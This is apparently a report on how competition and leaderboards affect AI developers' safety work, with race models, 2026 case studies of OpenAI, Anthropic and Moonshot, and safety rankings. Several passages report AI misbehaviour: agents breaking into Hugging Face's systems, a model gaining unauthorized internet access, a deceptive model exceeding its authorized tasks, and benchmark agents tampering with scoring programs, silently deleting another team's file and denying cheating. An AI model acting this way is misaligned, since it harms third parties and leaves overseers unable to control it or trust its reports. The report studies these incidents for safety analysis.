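Armstrong and colleagues found that a race can become more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. The next table shows the results of their formulas for teams with maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2.

| Number of teams | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capabilities | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows them all |
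|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When every team knows the others' capabilities, a leader far ahead can be careful, but one with a close rival has to cut corners to stay ahead. Leaderboards show rivals how close they are. In this example, though, publishing capabilities adds almost no danger when there are five or more teams, because the race is already so dangerous. When enmity between teams is low and skill matters little, publishing capabilities can even be safer than keeping them private.

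The result also depends on the assumption that even a tiny lead guarantees victory. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager instead assume that a lead only improves a competitor's chances. In their model, public information about capabilities reduces competition when it shows that rivals are far apart, but leads them to cut corners when it shows that they are close. Making capabilities public is often safer than keeping them private, unless small leads are very decisive.

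Small leads on Arena don't seem very decisive, since luck affects the order and many customers choose lower-ranked models. But the top models are close together, and information about rivals does the most harm when competitors are nearly level. Theory alone doesn't settle whether leaderboards make developers more or less careful.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or slow down AI development at any time while safety research advances steadily. If capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. In one version of the model, each extra unit of capability raises a firm's own profit by 2 and lowers its rival's by 1. Safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and the disaster rate is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. If that rate is below 0.5 per unit of time, the firms race.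 If it is above 1, constant racing is no longer stable, but keeping pace with safety is. Between 0.5 and 1, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that secretly stops holding back can build a longer lead before its rival notices. Public leaderboards do little about this because they mostly rank released models, and a developer deciding whether to slow down needs to know what its rivals have in development.

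But better monitoring doesn't always help. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can stop only once and aren't sure their rival is rational. If each firm can quickly see when the other stops, it may prefer to wait for the other to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster monitoring can therefore undermine an early stop, while very fast monitoring makes one possible again.

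### When safety pays for itself

Safety work sometimes helps a developer compete, although in all these models it slows the developer down or uses resources that could go toward winning. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI safer, and it also made chatbots much more useful. In OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

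In the worked example, suppose each unit spent on safety also raises the score half as much as a unit spent directly on the score. Each developer then spends 50 on safety without any agreement, the same amount as under the joint limit.

Customers can also punish carelessness. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which developers who ignore safety move faster and save money. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that the public finds out and refuses to use their products. Developers in that model share the market in proportion to their speed, so a careless developer that is 50% faster than a safe rival would get 60% of the market instead of half if it isn't exposed. Leaving aside the cost of precautions and the risk of disaster, its expected share falls below half if the chance of exposure is above one in six.

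*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) notes that legal liability and the value of reliable systems can stop competition from reducing safety. But customers reward only the safety they can see. They soon notice if a chatbot invents facts or insults people, but they are much less likely to notice whether its developer tested its ability to help make biological weapons, or how closely the developer monitors models inside the company. Competition could therefore increase visible safety work while reducing the rest, much as bonuses for test scores could make teachers neglect students' curiosity.

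### Whether developers are really in a race

Several critics think the word "race" misdescribes the incentives. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, points out that the speed at which many people are building AI doesn't prove that going fast is in their interest. Grace compares them to rival cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. If the horses contain soldiers, a city gains nothing by being first.

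*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, turns a similar argument into numbers. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. Suppose winning is worth W, a disaster costs D, and whoever builds the AI causes a disaster with probability p. If the other side holds back, building gives an expected payoff of

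(1 − p)·W − p·D

Holding back gives 0, so building is the worse choice when p, the chance of disaster, is greater than W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from a disaster. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, but would race if it expected the other to race. An agreement to hold back could then last without penalties, as long as each side could check on the other.

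This objection is strongest for catastrophes that would also destroy the winner. A developer that skips ordinary safety tests to launch sooner may bear only a small part of the resulting harm. The worked example is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer gains by spending more on its scores even when the other accepts the limit.

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), a paper by two law professors, raises a different objection, mainly about competition between the United States and China. It argues that AI has no finish line, that discoveries quickly leak to rivals, and that developers change places on leaderboards every month. Users also care about cost, speed and reliability. A temporary lead is therefore worth less than talk of a race suggests, which fits the OpenRouter data. If the prize in the worked example were 12 instead of 120, each developer would spend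 23 on its score and 77 on safety.

However, people may not adjust their behavior so closely to the payoffs. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a "Safe" choice moved a player forward one step and an "Unsafe" choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also had a higher immediate payoff but raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

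The researchers had predicted fewer Unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. In exploratory analyses, players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and when they were falling behind. The evidence on falling behind is weaker, since one measure was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The players also risked only their own winnings, unlike developers, whose models can harm the public.

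Arbel and Tokson worry that talk of a race damages safety, either by putting real pressure on developers or by giving them an excuse. In the worked example, developers' spending depends on what they believe the prize is worth. If they think first place is worth 120 when it is worth 12, they will still spend only 25 on safety.

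## Safety testing and release decisions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot

Showing that competition for rank has crowded out safety work requires evidence that safety work fell and that rank was the reason. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, there is a fair amount of evidence about whether safety work fell but very little about whether rank was the reason. Safety work at OpenAI lost out to other priorities in 2023 and 2024, and probably again in 2025. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training for safety reasons, the opposite of what simple crowding out would predict.

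### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Because that amount was fixed, the team's share would fall to 2% of the total if OpenAI's computing power later grew tenfold.

The team apparently never got even that much computing power. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month, and OpenAI broke up the team less than a year after announcing it. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that Leike publicly said safety had come second to products, and that OpenAI disputed this.

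If the reports are right, other work did crowd out safety research here, but revenue explains the decision better than rank does. OpenAI's models held first place on Arena for most of the safety team's existence, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed them in late March 2024. But OpenAI couldn't keep up with demand from paying customers, and in November 2023 it stopped accepting new ChatGPT Plus subscribers for about a month. Every chip it gave the safety team was one it couldn't use to serve subscribers or train the next model. Training the next model would, however, have helped with both revenue and rank.

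### Shorter tests and a clause about rivals

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Some testers of o3, which was due out that month, had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 before its 2023 launch. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release quickly and keep up with competitors. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

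Both accounts could be true. Automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks, but they mostly find problems people already knew to look for. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that testers discovered some dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI was also releasing models more often by 2025, so less testing per model doesn't necessarily mean less testing overall.

The timing of OpenAI's o3 release makes it the strongest case for rank having influenced a release decision. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on Arena on March 25, 2025. Ten days later, Altman announced that OpenAI would release o3, though he had said in February that it wouldn't sell the model separately. The model came out on April 16. Altman gave other reasons for the change, including that GPT-5 was proving harder to put together than expected. A better model from Google also threatened OpenAI's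 sales, so the dates alone can't show whether OpenAI was responding to the threat to its rank or to its sales.

On April 15 OpenAI also published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. A new clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would also have to stay more protective than the other developer.

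The last condition limits how far standards could fall. If every developer had the same clause and kept to it, nobody could be the first to loosen its safeguards. But one developer without such a rule could give all the others a reason to loosen theirs. The clause applies to dangerous releases, so a rival wouldn't trigger it just by taking first place on a leaderboard. OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause, and its best-known safety decisions in 2026 tightened its safeguards.

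### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The first pause followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents working on a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold.

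OpenAI wrote that the work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but didn't say how much. As it moved work into more secure systems, it gave safety and alignment researchers priority for computing power for at least a few weeks.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, was a second reason for slowing down. On August 7 the company decided that Astra might have reached the "critical" level in its framework, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems by itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that it had, and describes the safeguards OpenAI added while it delayed parts of the model's development and release. OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. It released Astra in early September, first to a limited set of organizations and then more widely to paying customers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says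 as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its November post *Managing frontier AI risk*. On September 28 Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The *Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

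Technical judgement explains these decisions best. OpenAI had just seen what its agents could do, and had flagged both Astra and GPT-6.1 in its own tests. Concern for rank would have pushed it toward the opposite decisions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led Arena the day before the news about GPT-6.1, and by late November OpenAI had no model in the top ten.

Revenue is harder to rule out. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, particularly for companies that want to give it access to their own systems. Investor pressure could also work in either direction. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions of dollars. Investors paying those prices expect steadily better models, but they would also dislike another break-in.

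The August announcement also contains evidence on the other side. Before the accident, OpenAI monitored the work it considered most dangerous but not every training run in which models used tools. It estimates that full monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, so monitoring selectively saved a good deal of computing power until OpenAI changed its mind because of the accident. Its earlier choice is consistent with crowding out, but also with an honest misjudgment of the risk.

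### What Anthropic removed from its policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the steps the company plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends that a developer whose models could greatly speed up AI research should make a strong argument that even spies from leading states couldn't steal and misuse them, but it "cannot commit" to meeting this standard alone.

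In return, Anthropic added ways for outsiders to check on it. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It must also publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and publicly grade itself against them.

Anthropic explained the change as a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* in an interview quoted by Semafor that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

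The company also had other reasons. In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped. Some of the strictest safeguards may be impossible for one company to put in place. The research organization RAND describes its highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible".

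Anthropic had already met its earlier, easier standard alone, "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It gave up a promise that it expected to become burdensome to keep.

### Promises that depend on rivals

An appendix to the new policy explains how rivals' behavior affects Anthropic's promises. The first three rows of this table summarize the appendix, and the last row covers the case they leave out. A "highly capable" model is, roughly, one that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

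| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| All rivals with such models can make that argument about their own | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it can |
| A rival adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
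| Rivals are close and at least one of them is careless | No promise to delay |

The last row describes the situation in which theory predicts the most corner-cutting, and competition at the top of the market was certainly close in 2026. Anthropic's own plans still apply in that situation, but they don't include stopping. The second row is more encouraging, because there Anthropic promises to cooperate if everyone else does. Such a promise can hold an agreement together when each side prefers mutual restraint to racing. But it requires "strong evidence" about every relevant rival, and Anthropic concedes that it will often not have enough information to know which situation it is in.

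A footnote in Anthropic's old policy already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, much as OpenAI's clause does. The 2026 revision made such an exception part of the policy's main design.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, judges the new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy more honest but warns that other developers may use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. This is a serious worry because other developers appear to have followed Anthropic before. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version, which Anthropic itself credits with encouraging imitation.

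The disagreement is therefore about how much rivals respond. Anthropic assumes that a lone pause would barely slow anyone else, as in the worked example, where B hardly changed its spending when A held back. Its critics think a company's example has more influence. The history so far partly supports both views. Other developers copied the written policy, which was easy to do, but none has yet had to decide whether to copy a long and costly pause.

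Competition clearly influenced the revision, and Anthropic said so. But Anthropic described a competition over who builds powerful AI and on what terms, and a leaderboard is at most a rough measure of who is ahead in it. Commercial survival and real doubts about the old thresholds both explain the revision better than leaderboard rank does.

### What Anthropic has done since

Anthropic's later record is mixed. The Next Web notes that the company held back its strongest model over safety concerns, but released a version of it four days before filing to go public. The timing suggests investor pressure, but a company would naturally want a new product on sale before a listing, and the dates don't show that Anthropic skipped any tests.

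When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too, after its model Claude took unauthorized actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and assigned security and safeguard work to researchers who normally do the first stage of training. Product teams stopped developing new features. Each group had to meet set security standards before returning to its usual work. The moves had begun in April, according to Fortune (2026).

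Here, safety and security work is taking staff from products, the reverse of crowding out. Incidents and the models' growing capabilities explain the moves better than any change in Anthropic's promises, since the company had weakened those promises two months before the moves began.

Anthropic also met one of its new safety goals, which was to build an automated system that finds ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it did so on October 6, almost three months ahead of schedule. A nonbinding goal can evidently still lead a company to do the work, though Anthropic chose this goal itself.

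On November 30 Anthropic announced a larger step, delaying the training of its latest model by at least six weeks to make sure that it met safety standards (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Anthropic's shares were by then trading on the Nasdaq, so it was accepting a delay that its investors could see.

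In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggests how holding back might also benefit a developer. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become "much more interested" in the practice. If he is right, caution helps developers attract good staff, which is also one reason they seek a high rank. His account is self-interested and he offers no numbers, but the mechanism is plausible. It would work best for practices that recruits can see before they join.

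Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, again without amounts.

Some critics consider these steps far too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and that developers should pause research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. On that view, six weeks is hardly a delay. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, spoke to more than two dozen sources about debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. He reports that employees who understand what releasing the newest models would mean fear executives will choose profits over safety. The article does not mention leaderboards. Anthropic told Mills that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

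### Moonshot's hacking score

Moonshot, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, has published a measurement of how much one safety decision lowered a model's score. When it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it planned to let anyone download the weights, the files needed to run the model. A developer can't recall released weights or monitor how people use them, so any dangerous skill in the model would be permanently available.

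During training, Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at breaking into software. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) attributes this to security material in the general training data and security problems among the reinforcement learning practice tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then compared the resulting model with a version trained with both left in.

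The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run an attacker's commands.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

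The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. They also moved it from above DeepSeek's rival open model to below it on this test. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the DeepSeek figure, which also comes from Moonshot.

But Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the 57 points that the uncut version had gained over Kimi K3, and the released model is still good at hacking. The test is Moonshot's own, so no public leaderboard recorded the drop. Moonshot led its launch post with coding results. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. A developer that cared a great deal about rank could easily have made the same choice, because few customers were looking at the test where the model lost points.

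Scores for the uncut version on public coding tests would show whether the cuts lowered Moonshot's rank. A score of 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 would mean the cuts kept Moonshot out of first place among those three models, while a score of 65.7% would mean they had no effect on its rank.

Moonshot's stated reason was that it didn't want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). Like OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's appendix, this standard depends on what other developers have done. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. As those models improve, Moonshot will consider more hacking skill acceptable, even though open weights lack the monitoring that comes with closed models.

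Politics probably mattered too. American and British government testers had found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, according to NIST, the US standards agency. In July, the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. China proposed its own export controls on AI hacking tools about a week before the release, but that left very little time to change the training data and retrain a model, so the proposal is unlikely to have caused the cuts unless Moonshot knew of it earlier. Moonshot was also planning to sell shares to the public, which would make a scandal expensive. Technical judgement and political risk are the explanations that best fit the decision, but the public evidence isn't enough to separate them.

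### What is known about safety budgets

None of the three companies has published its total safety budget, the number of people who work on safety, or the share of its computing power used for safety work. The available figures cover single decisions rather than yearly totals, so outsiders can't tell whether safety work has grown or shrunk relative to the companies' other work.

| Developer | Figure | What it measures |
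|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20% of the computing power secured by July 2023 | A promise to one team, which it reportedly didn't keep |
| OpenAI | Roughly 20% of the computing power used to run monitored models | The cost of monitoring, as of August 2026 |
| Anthropic | About 150 product engineers | Staff moved to security, reliability and privacy from April 2026 |
| Moonshot | 9.5 percentage points on a hacking test | The effect of removing security material from training |

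OpenAI's two 20% figures aren't comparable, because the first was a share of all the computing power it had at the time, for research, while the second is the extra computing power that monitoring adds to part of its work. If running monitored models took up a quarter of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring them would use the equivalent of another 5% of the total. That would still be a large amount, probably more than many outsiders would have guessed.

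Safety measures can also become cheaper. Anthropic reported in January 2025 that an early version of the filters it uses to block questions about weapons increased the computing needed to run a model by 23.7%. It later described the whole package of safeguards as affordable. A fall in safety spending might therefore reflect better engineering, as OpenAI says of its shorter tests, so safety budgets would be hard to interpret without measures of what the money achieved.

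### What it costs to hold back alone

No developer has published what it lost by pausing, but the rankings allow a rough estimate of the loss in rank. The top score on Arena rose by 18 points in the eight weeks to November 22, 2026, nearly all of it in one jump when Gemini 4 Argon replaced Claude Opus 5.5 in first place. A model tied for first just before the jump would still have won about 48% of votes against Argon. By waiting until after the jump to release such a model, a developer would have lost first place even though the model was nearly as good as Argon, and it couldn't have known in advance when the jump would come.

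Six weeks is also longer than either Opus 5.5 or Argon held first place. A developer whose main goal was to advertise a first place would lose a lot from a delay like Anthropic's.

Judging by the turnover on OpenRouter in 2025, a model may have less than ten months to sell before customers move on. A six-week delay would remove about a seventh of that time, provided the model's replacement still arrives on the original date. The company would lose more if the delay also pushed back later models, and less if customers kept paying for its older model while they waited.

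These estimates help explain why developers accept short pauses but ask for help with long ones. In July 2026, staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). A company can survive losing a few weeks, but if it stopped for a year while its rivals continued, it could lose most of its customers and the income that pays for its safety research.

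### Evidence that would isolate the effect of rank

Dates are the most useful missing data. For each model, a developer could publish when safety testers first received the version it later released, the hours and computing power they used, and the original planned and actual launch dates. Outsiders could then check whether testing gets shorter after a rival takes first place.

If a developer shortened safety testing after losing first place, that wouldn't be enough to show that rank was the cause, because a rival that takes first place usually has a better product as well. Comparing narrow losers with narrow winners would help, because both face much the same commercial threat. If the narrow losers then tested their next models for less time than the narrow winners did, rank would be the likely cause.

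Close races for first place have been too rare for researchers to reliably detect a small effect on testing time. Suppose testing times vary between launches with a standard deviation of 10 days, and losing first place cuts testing by 5 days. Researchers would need about 63 narrow losses and 63 narrow wins to have an 80% chance of detecting that cut at the usual significance level. Raman and colleagues found only 106 occasions in two and a half years on which one of 12 developers replaced its top model, and few of those involved a close race for first. Detecting a 10-day cut would take only about 16 narrow losses and 16 narrow wins, so a large effect might be detectable within a few years.

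Changes to the leaderboards could provide evidence sooner. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its index in October 2026, it changed which abilities counted, but the models stayed the same. If a developer then moved staff or computing power from safety to the newly added tests, although its customers' demands had not changed, it would have been chasing rank. Checking this would require internal records of who worked on what.

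A few outsiders may soon be able to see such records. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to that of employees. When a launch date changes, these evaluators could ask the people who changed it, while they still remember, why they did so and whether anyone in the meeting mentioned a leaderboard.

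## Ranking developers on safety

If developers care about rank, a safety ranking could give them a reason to be safer. Two organizations publish one. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on their policies and conduct. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, tests the models themselves.

### Grades for nine companies

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies, which the institute chose partly by their rank on Arena. Its 37 indicators span six domains and include whether outside experts tested a model before release, whether employees can safely report dangers, and how models score on public safety benchmarks.

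Seven experts on AI and its governance, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the companies on evidence that the institute had collected up to June 3. Each expert graded only some domains and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the domains. It also sent the companies a survey about practices they hadn't made public.

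| Developer | Grade, summer 2026 | Score (A = 4.0) | Grade, winter 2025 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | No |

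The top three companies did best at sharing information and worst at "existential safety", which covers their preparations for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. No company scored above D+ in that domain.

The experts grade against absolute standards, so all nine companies could earn an A, but their rank is still a positional good. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger limit. If every rival lowers its standards, their order can stay the same, just as it can when they all spend more. Anthropic kept first place, although the institute told it to reverse its retreat. Absolute grades should fall when companies retreat together, but among the top three, only OpenAI's grade fell.

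### How often agents cheat

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the institute's grades "are not certifications of how safely individual models perform". Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on December 1, 2026, comes closer to measuring the safety of individual models. It has 17 benchmarks, including one that tests how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks.

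*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Gray Swan tests AI agents for cheating. Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

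| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven of 20 places. Their order is uncertain, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between those models and Grok 4.7 is too large to be due to chance.

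The rates also depend heavily on the tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five leading models all cheated on cybersecurity tasks set by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that most did not admit it when asked. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one coding test.

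Agents may also behave worse in groups. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that runs agents in teams can't assume that a 0.8% rate will hold.

Gray Swan, which ranked OpenAI's model first, has a possible conflict of interest. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, also leads the OpenAI board committee that has the final say on releasing new models, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to developers. It says it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes, and Faisal mentions a written conflict-of-interest policy. The results don't look like simple favoritism.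 Gray Swan is developing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, but an Nvidia model did worst on Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads.

### The "race to the top"

Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety as well as ability, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The Future of Life Institute similarly wants its index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Its president, Max Tegmark, said the purpose of the 2024 edition was "not to shame anybody" (*IEEE Spectrum*, quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*).

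Anthropic's Dario Amodei has for years used the phrase "race to the top" to describe the effect of a good example, with or without a ranking. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that the idea was to "push the other players to do the right thing by setting an example". His main case was interpretability, research into what happens inside a model. He said that Anthropic worked on it for years without any commercial use for it, and that other companies then took it up, partly because they didn't want to look less responsible. On this account, the leader loses its advantage whenever rivals copy it, but everyone's models become safer.

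Developers do copy each other's safety practices, as they did with Anthropic's first safety policy, but they can also copy a retreat. The index reports that some of the developers that weakened their pledges to pause cited what competitors might do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the findings as a sign that voluntary safeguards are eroding before governments have replaced them. The practices that developers copy may also be inadequate. The index's reviewers doubt that interpretability is enough, because "detection is not prevention".

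Developers that changed a practice because of a poor grade are harder to find, and Meta is the best candidate. It failed in 2024, had a D by winter 2025 and rose to a D+ in 2026, after publishing a more detailed safety policy. Its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, now cover catastrophic risks. But American and European legal deadlines were approaching, and other companies expanded their policies at the same time, so the law explains Meta's improvement at least as well as embarrassment does. Of the eight companies graded in both winter 2025 and 2026, only Meta's grade rose, while four fell. The institute added two indicators and one expert between those editions, so some of the differences may come from changes in how it graded.

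xAI went the other way. It had answered the institute's survey for every earlier edition but didn't answer this one, and its grade fell from D to F. A company that expects a bad grade may prefer to stop cooperating.

### What a safety prize would buy

A race to the top works only if developers gain something by ranking higher, which usually means that buyers or regulators act on the ranking. The ranking must also be hard to game. Extending the earlier two-developer example shows how these conditions interact.

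In that example, the developers competed for a prize of 120, and each spent 75 of its 100 on performance and 25 on safety. Now suppose a safety ranking brings a second prize of 40, perhaps from contracts with cautious customers, which they share in proportion to their safety scores. Developers can raise those scores through real safety work or through cosmetic work, such as tuning a model for known safety tests, that makes nobody safer. Then

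payoff = 120 · (share of performance spending) + 40 · (share of total safety score) + 10 · ln(real safety spending)

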